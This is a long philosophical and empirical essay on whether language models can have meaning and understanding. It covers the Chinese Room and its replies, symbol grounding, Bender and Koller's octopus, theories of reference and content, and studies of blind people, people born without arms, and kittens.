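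David Cole pointed out that real conversations cover much more than hamburgers. Suppose someone asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will not give Searle's height or describe his breakfast. If anybody understands the Chinese, it is somebody else, whose beliefs and memories come from the program, so Searle's ignorance does not show that nobody understands. Haugeland made a similar point more bluntly when he told Pagondiotis that nobody had ever suggested the processor would understand Chinese.

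Searle thought it absurd that a second mind could exist in him merely because he had the right inputs, outputs and program. By that reasoning, his stomach might understand things too, since someone could also describe it as processing information. But to block Searle's inference, Cole needs to show only that something else could understand even if the man does not. To show that the system does understand, its defenders would need a theory of what makes a state about something.

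The robot reply puts the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have causal connections to real objects such as hamburgers. Searle first responded that this concedes his main point by admitting that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot, doing the computer's job. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he knows neither fact. He concluded that having more symbols to match would not add to his understanding.

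Searle's argument implies that adding a body would not give an AI's words meaning, so anyone who thinks it would has to reject his answer. Some readers have missed this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 2007 textbook according to which the Chinese Room shows that meaning requires embodied experience, which is close to the view Searle was attacking.

There are good reasons to doubt Searle's answer. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man passing symbols along inside the robot's head is a strange link between a camera and a computer. Even if this link gives the symbols no meaning, another might. But sensors alone don't explain meaning. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues, against Searle's conclusion, that language models can have meaningful internal representations, yet it doesn't treat sensors as a special source of meaning. Connecting the word "football" to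 images of a pitch and sensations of kicking only connects one representation to others, which doesn't explain what makes the images about football.

In the brain simulator reply, the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responded by replacing the neurons with water pipes, operated by the man in the Chinese room. The man follows his English rules to turn valves, with each connection corresponding to a synapse, until the pipes produce the right Chinese answers. Searle said that neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese, because the simulation copies the pattern of firing but not whatever gives the brain its power to produce intentional states.

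The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew out an odd consequence of this answer. Suppose surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the old cells did. The patient goes on talking as before. If Searle is right that the biology matters, at some stage the patient's words may stop meaning anything, and nobody, including the patient, could report the change. Searle could accept this, but it makes his view much less plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no consensus on whether the argument is sound, more than four decades after Searle published it.

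### Dennett's denial

Dennett rejected the distinction on which Searle's argument depends. He thought that describing something as having beliefs and desires is a way of predicting what it will do, and that this is as true of people as of chess programs. In his view, if the description predicts its behavior well enough, the thing has intentionality in the only sense there is.

He defended this with a story about someone who wants to see the 25th century. The traveller plans to hibernate in a capsule until 2401 and builds a robot to carry the capsule. The robot must find energy, avoid danger and compete or bargain with other robots for supplies, with nobody awake to direct it. It will therefore need to make its own plans, some of which may go against the traveller's interests. According to the usual view, these plans are about things only in a derived sense, because someone built the robot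 for a purpose.

But natural selection shaped human bodies in much the same way, to carry genes into the future. If the robot's intentionality is derived because of its origin, so is ours. Dennett accepted this conclusion, holding that human thoughts get their intentionality from natural selection, a process that does not think.

One objection to Dennett's view is that a woman who looks out of the window and thinks she sees a horse has that thought whether or not anyone finds it useful to say so. His view also seems to need an interpreter who finds the description useful, and that person's own thoughts must be about something. Dennett accepted that when two interpretations of a state work equally well, there is no further fact about what it means. Many philosophers find this hard to believe about their own thoughts. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) takes a position similar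 to Dennett's, rejecting the distinction for both brains and machines, but leaves open whether Searle has a point about how a system acquired its abilities.

If Dennett is right, the intentionality objection fails at its second step. Current AI systems may lack many things that people have, but original intentionality would not be one of them.

### Content from function and training

*Teleosemantics*, the theory that a state's content depends on its function, is a position between Searle's and Dennett's. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) illustrates this with the heart. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but their function is pumping because that is why natural selection kept them. Similarly, a state in a frog's brain that triggers its tongue could be about food because its function is to detect food. When the frog snaps at a lead pellet, the state still means "food" and is mistaken.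 A theory based only on causes would have trouble explaining the mistake, because the pellet caused the state just as a fly would have.

The theory has well-known difficulties. It is unclear whether the frog's state means "food", "fly" or "small dark moving thing", since detecting any of these would have fed its ancestors. People can think about iPads, which played no part in human evolution. Another difficulty is Swampman, an imaginary exact copy of a person that a lightning bolt creates by accident. He has no evolutionary history, so on a strict version of the theory he has no thoughts, although he talks just like the original.

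Language models have no evolutionary history either, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) notes that any theory based only on evolution will struggle to explain them. But learning may also give a state its function, which would help with iPads as well. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a kind of artificial selection. Training keeps the connection strengths that reduce a model's errors, so their function is whatever they do to reduce those errors. Sometimes they do this by building an internal model of a situation, such as the positions of pieces on a game board.

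A model's states could then have content of their own, but the content depends on what training selects for. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model predicts the next piece of text and is corrected towards what the writer actually wrote, which rewards probable words whether or not they are true. Later fine-tuning can penalise a response because its meaning is wrong for the situation. For example, a pre-trained model that completes a sentence with a popular myth about the Great Wall of China has arguably produced what pre-training rewards, because people often write the myth. If the model had also been fine-tuned for accuracy, the same words would be a mistake about the wall.

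Even if this account works, it may not show that a model has a mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod's argument that a model's sentences are really about things because the model produces them by using a correspondence between its internal states and the world. The paper replies that a sentence could be about Paris in this way without the model meaning anything by it. That reply is fair, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that the words have only the meaning readers give them.

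Supporters of teleosemantics can accept Searle's conclusion that a program by itself has no content, because they think content also requires a history. A man who follows the program's steps in a room would learn nothing of that history, so his ignorance proves little. Fred Dretske, who helped develop this kind of theory, agreed with Searle that adding machines do not literally add. He thought a machine could not have original intentionality when it was built but could acquire it by learning. Today's models get their abilities from training, so on his view the question is whether training is the right sort of learning. Searle rejected all such theories because he believed that a state with original intentionality must at least be capable of becoming conscious.

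### Recent defences

Several recent defenders of the objection also appeal to consciousness or something close to it. The title of one paper, *No Consciousness? No Meaning (and no AGI)*, implies that meaning requires consciousness and that AGI requires meaning. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) applies Searle's distinction to language models but takes no position on what original intentionality consists of. It says only that original intentionality may have a physical basis, so a future machine might have it.

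In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (Arnold, 2026), the interviewer reconstructs the philosopher Tim Crane's argument about points of view, and Crane endorses the reconstruction. On this argument, anything with a mind has a single perspective on the world. A chatbot's underlying model may be answering hundreds of thousands of people at once, in ways that would suggest a breakdown if the answers all came from one person. Such an architecture cannot support a single perspective, so it cannot support a mind.

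Cole's defence of the systems reply suggests an answer. He imagined one computer answering some questions in Chinese and others in Korean, with different memories and opinions in each language. He argued that if there were any minds here, there would be two, and neither would be identical to the computer. By the same reasoning, the many conversations show at most that the underlying network is not one mind. A company could also run a copy of the model for a single agent that keeps its own memory for years. Crane would probably deny that this agent had a mind, but he would need a reason other than the many conversations.

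Crane also thinks that "intelligent" is a term of assessment, like "rational", and does not name a hidden quantity. He concludes that there is no single scale of intelligence with bacteria at the bottom and humans near the top, and no such thing as superintelligence. This is a reasonable objection to some talk of superintelligence, but a weaker one to a definition like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, which scores abilities separately. Crane agrees that people can sensibly ask what human cognitive capacities are.

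### What the argument implies for AGI

Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect. He also grants that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide enough range of situations, we would find it irresistible to attribute intentionality to it until we learned that it was running a program. His argument therefore allows for a machine that does everything a person does. If AGI is defined by performance, such a machine would count as AGI even if it understood nothing.

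Searle's argument also has no timeline, so someone could accept all of it and still expect AGI in 2028. The inference from a lack of consciousness to a lack of AGI has the same gap at its last step, unless AGI is defined to require real understanding. Under that definition, the critic can say that AGI has not arrived, but a machine able to do all the same work might still arrive when forecasters predicted.

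The objection yields a forecast only if a critic drops Searle's assumption and argues that a system without real content will perform worse. Haugeland makes the most promising argument of this kind. He told Pagondiotis that a claim can be about something only if it can be right or wrong about it, and that scientists put their claims at risk by testing them against observation. Testing works only if scientists care about the result. Someone who "didn't give a damn" when theory and observation conflicted could not be a scientist. When repeated efforts to repair a theory fail, at least some scientists must be willing to abandon it entirely.

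Haugeland was confident that computers were incapable of this sort of responsibility, because people can refuse to follow a rule, while a computer cannot refuse to run its highest-priority program. But this doesn't show that a computer will be careless about truth, because the program it cannot refuse might direct it to check its claims and abandon those that fail.

Haugeland's account suggests a test. A system that does not care about truth should leave contradictions unresolved even when it has the knowledge and skill to resolve them. Researchers could give an AI a long project with data that conflict with its working theory, without mentioning the conflict, and ask a second copy directly whether the data and theory agree. If the second copy reliably finds the conflict while the first keeps working without addressing it, the first copy's failure is not due to a lack of ability. This would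 support Haugeland's claim, especially if the gap persisted after further training. It would count against his claim if AI systems noticed such conflicts unprompted about as often as good scientists do, and sometimes abandoned the theory as a result.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a small example of the failure Searle had in mind. In 2024 ChatGPT answered that it understood English words, then minutes later agreed with Searle that it lacked genuine comprehension, without acknowledging the contradiction. A single exchange with an old model is weak evidence, especially on a subject where training may have shaped its answers, and people also contradict themselves about their own minds.

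Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes, describes a narrower prediction of Haugeland's. Some stories make sense only to a reader who knows what it is to feel guilt, shame or embarrassment, and he argued that a translator without a self to embarrass would make mistakes translating one into German. An easy test would be to have professional translators and a language model translate the same unpublished stories, then ask German readers to judge the results without knowing which was which. If the model kept missing the point of the embarrassing scenes but handled the others well, that would be some evidence for Haugeland's prediction. If readers found no difference, a translator would not need to feel embarrassment to convey it, at least when it had learned from the writing of people who do.

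A defender might respond to good results by saying that the machine only acts as if it cares. *Computers don't give a damn* (Crane, 2020), a book review that takes its title from Haugeland's phrase, calls "genuine thinking machines" improbable in its subtitle. The word "genuine" can make the claim untestable, but if a machine acts as if it cares, reliably and for as long as the work lasts, there is no practical reason to expect AGI to arrive later.

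Critics can also use evolution to link understanding to performance. Natural selection can favour a trait only if it affects how an organism fares, so if understanding made no difference to behaviour, as Searle's room suggests, it is hard to see why it evolved. A critic could infer that understanding must be useful, so systems without it will fall behind somewhere. But a critic who argues this way gives up Searle's claim that a room without understanding could match a native speaker. The argument also shows only that understanding was one useful solution for animals with brains, and engineers may have found another.

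## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

The man in Searle's room could work there for years without learning any Chinese. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone or anything in that position could learn what symbols mean. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese using only a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry defines one unfamiliar word with others, so looking those up leads only to more unfamiliar words.

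Harnad considered the task of learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone. Someone who already speaks another language would find this very hard but perhaps not hopeless, since cryptologists do decipher ancient languages by drawing on their first language and their experience of the world. Harnad thought that learning Chinese this way as a first language would be impossible, and that a program that only manipulates symbols faces a similar task.

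### Harnad's way out of the dictionary

Harnad's solution was to tie some words, such as "horse", to categories that the senses can pick out. Seeing a horse produces an internal copy of the shape it casts on the retina, and comparing two such copies shows how alike two animals look. But the copies cannot show whether an animal is a horse or a donkey, because the shapes blend into one another. For that, a learner has to find the features that reliably separate horses from everything else, mostly through experience. The name "horse" then attaches to whatever detects those features. He suggested that a neural network could learn these features.

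Once a learner has enough words of this kind, descriptions can supply the rest. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from one sentence. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, examines how many words a learner would need at the start. It treats the dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word to the words it helps define, and looks for the smallest set of words from which the arrows lead to all the others. According to Harnad's *Language Writ Large* (2024), the smallest possible set has only about 1,000 words, and many different sets of that size would do.

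In *Language Writ Large*, a conversation with GPT-4, Harnad admits that ChatGPT's abilities surprised him but denies that it understands anything. He thinks it lacks even indirect grounding, because a definition helps only someone who already knows the words in it. A person can learn a new word from ChatGPT, just as they can from a dictionary, but in both cases the words depend on the people who wrote the text. He suspects that very large amounts of language have regularities that help a model do so well without grounding. The basic objection persists in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which also describes text as ungrounded.

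### The octopus and the bear

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller apply the problem to language models. They define *form* as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes or movements of the mouth. They define *communicative intent* as what a speaker wants to convey or get done, which concerns something outside language. Meaning is the relation between form and communicative intent, written M ⊆ E × I. It is a set of pairs (e, i), in which e is an expression and i is an intent that someone can use e to convey. Understanding an expression means working out i from e.

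Bender and Koller also define *conventional meaning*, the part of an expression's meaning that stays the same whenever people use it. The conventional meaning of "It's cold in here" is about temperature, but the speaker's intent may be to get somebody to shut the window. A system that learns only from form receives expressions without the intents or conventional meanings, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn how expressions relate to either, however much text it gets.

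They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus cannot build one, because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but it answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B often said. A takes this as a sensible reply. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus cannot help, and that A would discover the deception if she survived.

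Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form will fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", so the behaviour of real models can be evidence against their view. They argue that because people constantly have new things to say, the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This step is weak because a system that generalises does not need to memorise, just as a pocket calculator can add two numbers that nobody has added before.

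The bear example also combines two problems. The octopus has no experience of sticks, and it has read only two people's messages, whereas a language model has been trained on many accounts of people defending themselves. The real B couldn't see A's sticks either. He would have to rely on her description and what he knew about sticks, so the example tests whether reading about sticks can replace handling them when A only needs advice. A better test of whether the octopus connects words with objects would be to ask it to pick out a coconut from several objects. If it had never connected any word with anything it saw, it could only guess.

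In another example, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never shown what any program does when it runs. They say it would be absurd to expect this model to work out a program's output. Critics pointed out that the code includes unit tests, which state what output a given input should produce. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn from these, but only if its developers had equipped it to interpret them, which would give it partial grounding.

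Ordinary writing contains something similar to unit tests. For example, a character in a novel says that it's cold, and in the next line another character gets up to shut the window. Bender and Koller could reply that the narration is only more form, but the text of a unit test is also form. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network can learn to use such clues without being specially built to do so.

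Another argument against learning meaning from text alone comes from how children learn. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German, and babies in one experiment learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a person but not from a recording. This suggests that children need to share attention with someone to learn a language. These findings are weaker evidence about neural networks, which learn differently and from far more language. If they did apply to networks, adding pictures and sound to a model's training would not be enough, since television has both.

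*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns that critics often conflate the complaint that a model's words have no connection to things with the complaint that the model has no intention of communicating. A robot might reliably fetch coconuts when asked and still have no intention of communicating. The main replies to the octopus argument mostly address the first complaint.

### Meaning from the roles of words

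In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that a word's meaning comes mainly from its connections with other concepts, a view philosophers call *conceptual role theory*. A postage stamp, for example, is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. People who know the word can recognise stamps they have never thought about before, such as stamps made of glass, stamps too small to see, or stamps bigger than a house for very large packages. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the things a word refers to cannot determine its meaning. Conceptual role theory also explains how "justice" can have a meaning when there is no object to point to.

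Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can teach conceptual roles because people who had the concepts wrote it. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity produced. They also cite a mathematical result that following a single measurement over time is sometimes enough to reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions. This doesn't show that language is such a system, but it does show that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can recover from limited data. On their view, the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like, but has other parts. They object that Bender and Koller assume, without demonstrating it, that reference is the key to meaning.

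This account faces a difficulty because the same set of relations can fit more than one world. In a mirror image of our world, people would use "left" for what we call right. Their books could match ours word for word, so the relations between words cannot settle which side "left" refers to. *The Vector Grounding Problem* argues more generally that indefinitely many networks of representations are coherent, and something else has to connect one of them to our world. Piantadosi and Hill do not claim that roles account for all of meaning, and they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role. Leaving reference unsettled may not matter for many purposes. A system with the right relations can still reason correctly about left and right, and would make mistakes only when it had to physically turn left.

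### Reference inherited from speakers

Suppose some ants happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. Luke, who has read one inaccurate sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, sends you a text message with the same words. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, point out that the ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantial belief about him is wrong, but his word still refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of the name goes back to the man himself.

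This is an example of *externalism*, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but when they say "elm" they mean elms, because they use the word for whatever experts call elms.

A language model's training text has the same kind of history. The argument that the model gets only form leaves out this history, which can fix what a word refers to even if the word's user knows nothing about it. Mandelkern and Linzen think the important question is whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, as Luke does and the ants do not, but they leave it open. Membership may require an intention to use words as other people do. A child can have that intention without ever thinking about it, but it is unclear whether a model can have it.

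They end with Izzy, a hypothetical person who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for exchanging text. If he learned to converse, most people would accept that his words referred to things outside the chamber. A critic could reply that we accept this too readily because Izzy is human and presumably has desires, such as wanting to leave.

On this account, referring to something takes very little knowledge. Luke can talk about Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, and a model could talk about bears without being able to help someone fend one off. The account is therefore a reply to the claim that a model's words don't refer to anything, but not to Bender and Koller's prediction that the model will fail.

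### Content from feedback

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how a network that processes vectors, or lists of numbers, could represent the world. They think it needs a causal connection to the world, which can run through other people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because we have heard about it from others. They think the network also needs a standard by which it can be wrong about the world, and not just about which word comes next.

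They find this standard in training on human feedback. Developers have a model produce several answers to each question, and people rank the answers by criteria that usually include truthfulness. A second model learns to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second would rank highly. Because the rankings depend partly on the facts, making true statements becomes one of the model's functions, and a false statement is a failure to perform that function.

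More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that other kinds of learning could have the same effect. For example, someone might show a model a few colour names with their numerical codes, then ask for the code of another colour. Whether the answer is right depends on the colour. A model that learns to predict records of a board game may also have to learn the rules, which would give it a standard for being wrong about the game.

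People reward what they believe, or what sounds convincing, so the function of a model trained on human feedback might be to please them. Teleosemantics has a similar problem in saying what the frog's brain state is about. Feedback from a program that runs code or checks a proof is less open to this objection. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a different doubt, that models might be just as successful without this grounding. If so, the account would not help anyone predict what models can do. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's states can be about things, and take no position on whether the model understands them.

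### Thought without senses

These accounts all concern how a system's words or states come to mean something. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), David Chalmers asks whether a being with no senses could think at all. He starts with the "floating man", a thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, in which a man comes into existence fully formed, hanging in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that he cannot feel them. Avicenna held that the man would still know that he existed.

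The floating man has senses that he isn't using, so Chalmers imagines a *pure thinker*, which has never had any senses or mental images. It might do arithmetic and prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Chalmers argues that if we can coherently imagine something, it is possible unless we find a reason why not. He considers and rejects several such reasons. For example, there is good evidence that the human concept of red depends partly on the senses, but much less that the concept of two does. Similarly, some thinking may depend on the body or on action, but this doesn't show that all of it must.

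A pure thinker could think about itself, logic, causes and physical laws. It could not fully grasp redness or dancing, and it could not think about Barack Obama by name because it would have no connection with him. If it could also exchange text with people, it could learn the name from them and begin to think about Obama, but its idea of red would still be incomplete.

A critic can deny that a pure thinker is possible. If thinking depends on the senses in some hidden way, we only seem to be imagining a thinker without them. Chalmers accepts that future discoveries might show this, at least for human thought. He also thinks that a person born with no working senses would very probably never become able to think. His argument therefore targets the claim that thinking requires the senses. Even if it succeeds, it does not show that training on text can produce a thinker, and he doesn't say that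 it does.

### What a model's word "water" refers to

Suppose a model trained only on text writes, "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain." The accounts differ on whether "water" in that sentence refers to water.

| Account | Does "water" refer to water? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harnad | Not for the model | The model has never learned to pick out water through its senses, and it has no grounded words with which to define it. Readers supply the connection. |
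| Bender and Koller | The model has not learned that it does | In training, the model saw the word but nothing outside language that people were using it to talk about. |
| Piantadosi and Hill | The word has much of its meaning, whether or not the model could point to water | The model connects water with rain, thirst and boiling. It lacks water's look and feel, but people also had a concept of water before they knew it was H₂O. |
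| Mandelkern and Linzen | Yes, if the model belongs to our speech community | The history of the word leads back to water. |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Yes, if training gave the model a standard of truth | People's dealings with water shaped the text, and feedback penalised false statements. |
| Chalmers | Yes, if the model can think or refer at all | Other speakers connect the model's thought to water, though it may not know how water feels. |

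The philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth example helps to distinguish these accounts. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different chemical from H₂O. People there call it "water", and before the development of chemistry, nobody could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argued that "water" nevertheless refers to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth.

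Suppose the same model were trained on both planets, on identical text from before the discovery of chemistry. Its words would have the same roles in both places, so those roles alone could not make them refer to different liquids. On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, the words' different histories could. Both copies would still give the same answers about boiling a kettle, so people can disagree about what a model's words refer to and still agree about everything it can do.

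*Understanding AI* (2024) applies theories of meaning to language models and concludes that they already understand language in an elementary sense. In his debate slides, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, Chalmers (2023) distinguishes behaving as if one understands from experiencing understanding. He thinks current models may show the behavior without having the experience, and that whether they "really" understand eventually becomes a question about words.

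### Images, sound and the results of actions

The leading models no longer learn only from text, and Bender and Koller's argument does not cover models that learn in other ways. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of symbols, and they call adding photographs or records of interaction an exciting line of research. But the added data must be connected with the language. A model trained on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs would still not learn to say how many dogs in a picture were jumping. Captions provide that connection. Similarly, a model that runs its own programs and sees the output gets what the Java example left out. Critics can still make the practical objection that today's models have too little of this experience.

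Chalmers doubts that models need sensory grounding to perform well enough on cognitive tasks. His evidence includes GPT-4, which did about equally well on standardised tests such as law exams with and without the ability to process images. Law exams barely test visual understanding, so this result is stronger evidence about legal reasoning than about spatial tasks such as judging whether a sofa will fit round a bend.

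Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding images or a body would not automatically ground a model. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the recordings. However rich the recordings, the network would still be learning from other people's contact with the world. They make a similar point about SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The robot acts in the real world, but the language model learns nothing from whether the robot succeeds.

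Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with an agent in a virtual world that looks at an unfamiliar object and receives the text "This is a dax". When the agent is later told to pick up a dax, it gets a reward only if it succeeds. They have little doubt that the agent's word refers to the object, because the agent learned to use the word by getting things right and wrong.

Harnad thinks grounding words takes more than pictures with captions. In 1990 he wrote that a sensory copy of an object does not mean that object, any more than the image in a camera does. He now says that grounding requires learning by trial and error to do the right thing with the right kind of thing, such as eating it or naming it. His standard is a robot whose words and physical behaviour are both indistinguishable from a person's. He also thinks Searle's argument would not apply to such a robot, because Searle could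 carry out a program's steps himself but could not become the robot, since sensing and moving are not just computation. A simulated body would presumably fail this standard because its sensing and moving would be just computation.

Harnad's own work on dictionaries suggests that a robot could start learning meaning without being able to do everything people do with their bodies. If it learned a well-chosen set of about 1,000 words through its senses and actions, it could learn the rest from definitions.

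## Evidence from people and animals with limited senses or movement

If a learner must tie some words to the world through its senses and actions, it matters which senses and actions are enough. Researchers can't raise a child without a body to see what it fails to learn, but they can study people born blind or without arms, and animals they have kept from moving.

### Movement and the perception of depth

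In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether a kitten can learn to use its eyes without moving itself around. They raised most of their ten pairs of kittens in the dark until the animals were 8 to 12 weeks old. Then, for three hours a day, they put each pair in a small carousel with patterned walls. One kitten walked around in a harness, and its movements carried the other in a box with its legs inside. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

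Held and Hein then put each kitten on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and a long drop on the other. Every active kitten climbed down on the shallow side in all 12 trials. The passive kittens chose the shallow side about half the time, as expected by chance.

Held and Hein's passive kittens were in a similar position to a model that learns from video, since they saw only what another animal's movements showed them. But they caught up after two days of running about in a lighted room, so they could quickly learn whatever they had missed. Another possible explanation for their failure is that they had no reason to pay attention. The psychologist Richard Walk later reported that kittens unable to walk around could still learn to avoid the drop if they had toy cars to watch.

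Most human babies become wary of drops only after some weeks of crawling. Babies who crawl also get better at finding hidden objects than babies of the same age who don't. Crawling might not be the cause, since babies who crawl early may be ahead in other ways. To address this, Audun Dahl, Joseph Campos and colleagues (2013) let some infants practise driving a small motorised cart before they could crawl. When the experimenters later lowered infants towards the deep side of a visual cliff, the drivers' hearts sped up more than those of infants without the practice.

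This is good evidence that controlling one's own movement teaches something about space, but weaker evidence that this learning requires a particular kind of body. The infants in the carts learned without using their arms and legs to get around. If control is what matters, a simulated body might provide it too.

### What people born blind know about appearance

The philosopher John Locke argued that no amount of explanation could make a blind person understand colour. Someone blind from birth might learn to say that marigolds are yellow, but might think that "yellow" is the name of a texture.

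Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 adults who were born blind and 20 sighted adults. They handed out cards with the names of 30 animals, in print or Braille, and had each person sort the animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. One might expect blind people to learn such things from sighted people's descriptions, in which case they should do best on whatever is easiest to describe. Colour was much the easiest. Sighted people needed only a word or two to label each pile, and they mostly used the same words. Their labels for the shape piles were long and varied. But the blind participants agreed with the sighted most about shape and least about colour:

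| Feature | Correlation between the blind and sighted groups' sorting (1 is perfect agreement) | How easily sighted people put it into words (higher is easier) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Kim and colleagues think that the blind participants mostly worked out an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Anyone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not much about its colour. The blind participants' answers fit this explanation. Half of them mistakenly said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked to pick the odd shape out of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, most blind people chose the giraffe, while most sighted people chose the parrot. Most blind participants also correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily, while most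 sighted participants said skin.

Locke could still be partly right. The word "round" reminds blind people of things they have felt, but they have no experience of white to associate with a polar bear. Kim, Elli and Bedny could not rule this out as a reason for the poor agreement on colour.

A second study looked at whether blind people understand how colour works, beyond knowing which things have which colour. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Aheimer and colleagues asked blind and sighted people what colour something was, why it was that colour, and how likely two examples were to match. The blind participants were less likely to know that a banana is yellow. But they agreed with sighted people about which things come in consistent colours, judging that two bananas probably match and two cars may not. The two groups also made similar judgements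 about imaginary objects. According to Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022), even a blind person who said that polar bears were black gave the sensible reason that black would absorb heat and keep the bear warm.

This is strong evidence against the idea that words can only convey shallow facts about things the learner has not perceived. If anything, the blind participants had missed some of the shallow facts but learned the explanations. It doesn't show that the explanations came from language alone, because people born blind have handled bananas, ridden in cars and felt warmth.

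A language model has done none of this, so it makes a useful comparison. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, by Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, reports a study in which participants guessed how many colours 60 manufactured objects would have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, with colour useful to one and irrelevant to the other. The participants were 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a version of GPT-4 without access to images.

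All three groups gave more colours to the objects for which colour is useful. On average, each blind person's answers correlated at 0.59 with those of a large sighted group, compared with 0.72 for each sighted person's. GPT-4's answers correlated at about 0.5 on average with those of both blind and sighted people. So a learner that has never touched a book can get much of the information needed for this task from text, although GPT-4 matched people less closely than people matched one another. The explanations also differed. A blind participant said that bright colours in a fairy-tale book "grab a kid's attention". GPT-4 explained its answer about the manual by referring to "most I've seen", although it had never seen one.

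People who lack a sense may also make up for it in ways that a model cannot. In people born blind, parts of the brain that normally handle vision respond to language instead. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* suggests this extra capacity may explain why blind people seem to understand grammatically difficult sentences better than sighted people do.

### Recognising actions without arms

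According to one influential theory, people recognise what someone else is doing by covertly imitating it. When we see a person cutting with scissors, our brains prepare the motor commands we would use to do the same, and we understand the action because we know what those commands achieve. If the theory is right, people born without arms should have trouble recognising this action, because they have never had commands for using scissors.

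Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested five people born without arms and concluded that they did not need to imitate an action to recognise it. The researchers later tested three more and reported the results for all eight in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023). The participants watched an actress mime 20 actions, such as playing the guitar. Each clip started at a third of a second and got longer in steps until the viewer could name the action. The participants born without arms needed a median of 4.3 steps, compared with 4.7 for 27 people with typical limbs.

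The results differed in a harder test, where participants watched an actor shown only as 12 moving dots marking the head and main joints. The seven participants with at least partly typical legs recognised a median of 18 out of 20 actions that did not depend on the arms, but only 10 out of 20 that did. The comparison group scored 17 and 14. The eighth participant, who had no legs either, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. Nearly everyone recognised nearly all of the same arm actions in ordinary videos.

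In 2016 Vannuscorps and Caramazza thought that vision alone was enough even for the moving dots, because two of the first five participants had done well with them. After studying more people, they changed their minds and now think that people normally recognise actions by sight, but that covert imitation helps when the picture is poor. If they are right, lacking a particular body part makes actions harder to recognise only in unusual and difficult material, and an experimenter who used only ordinary videos would miss the effect.

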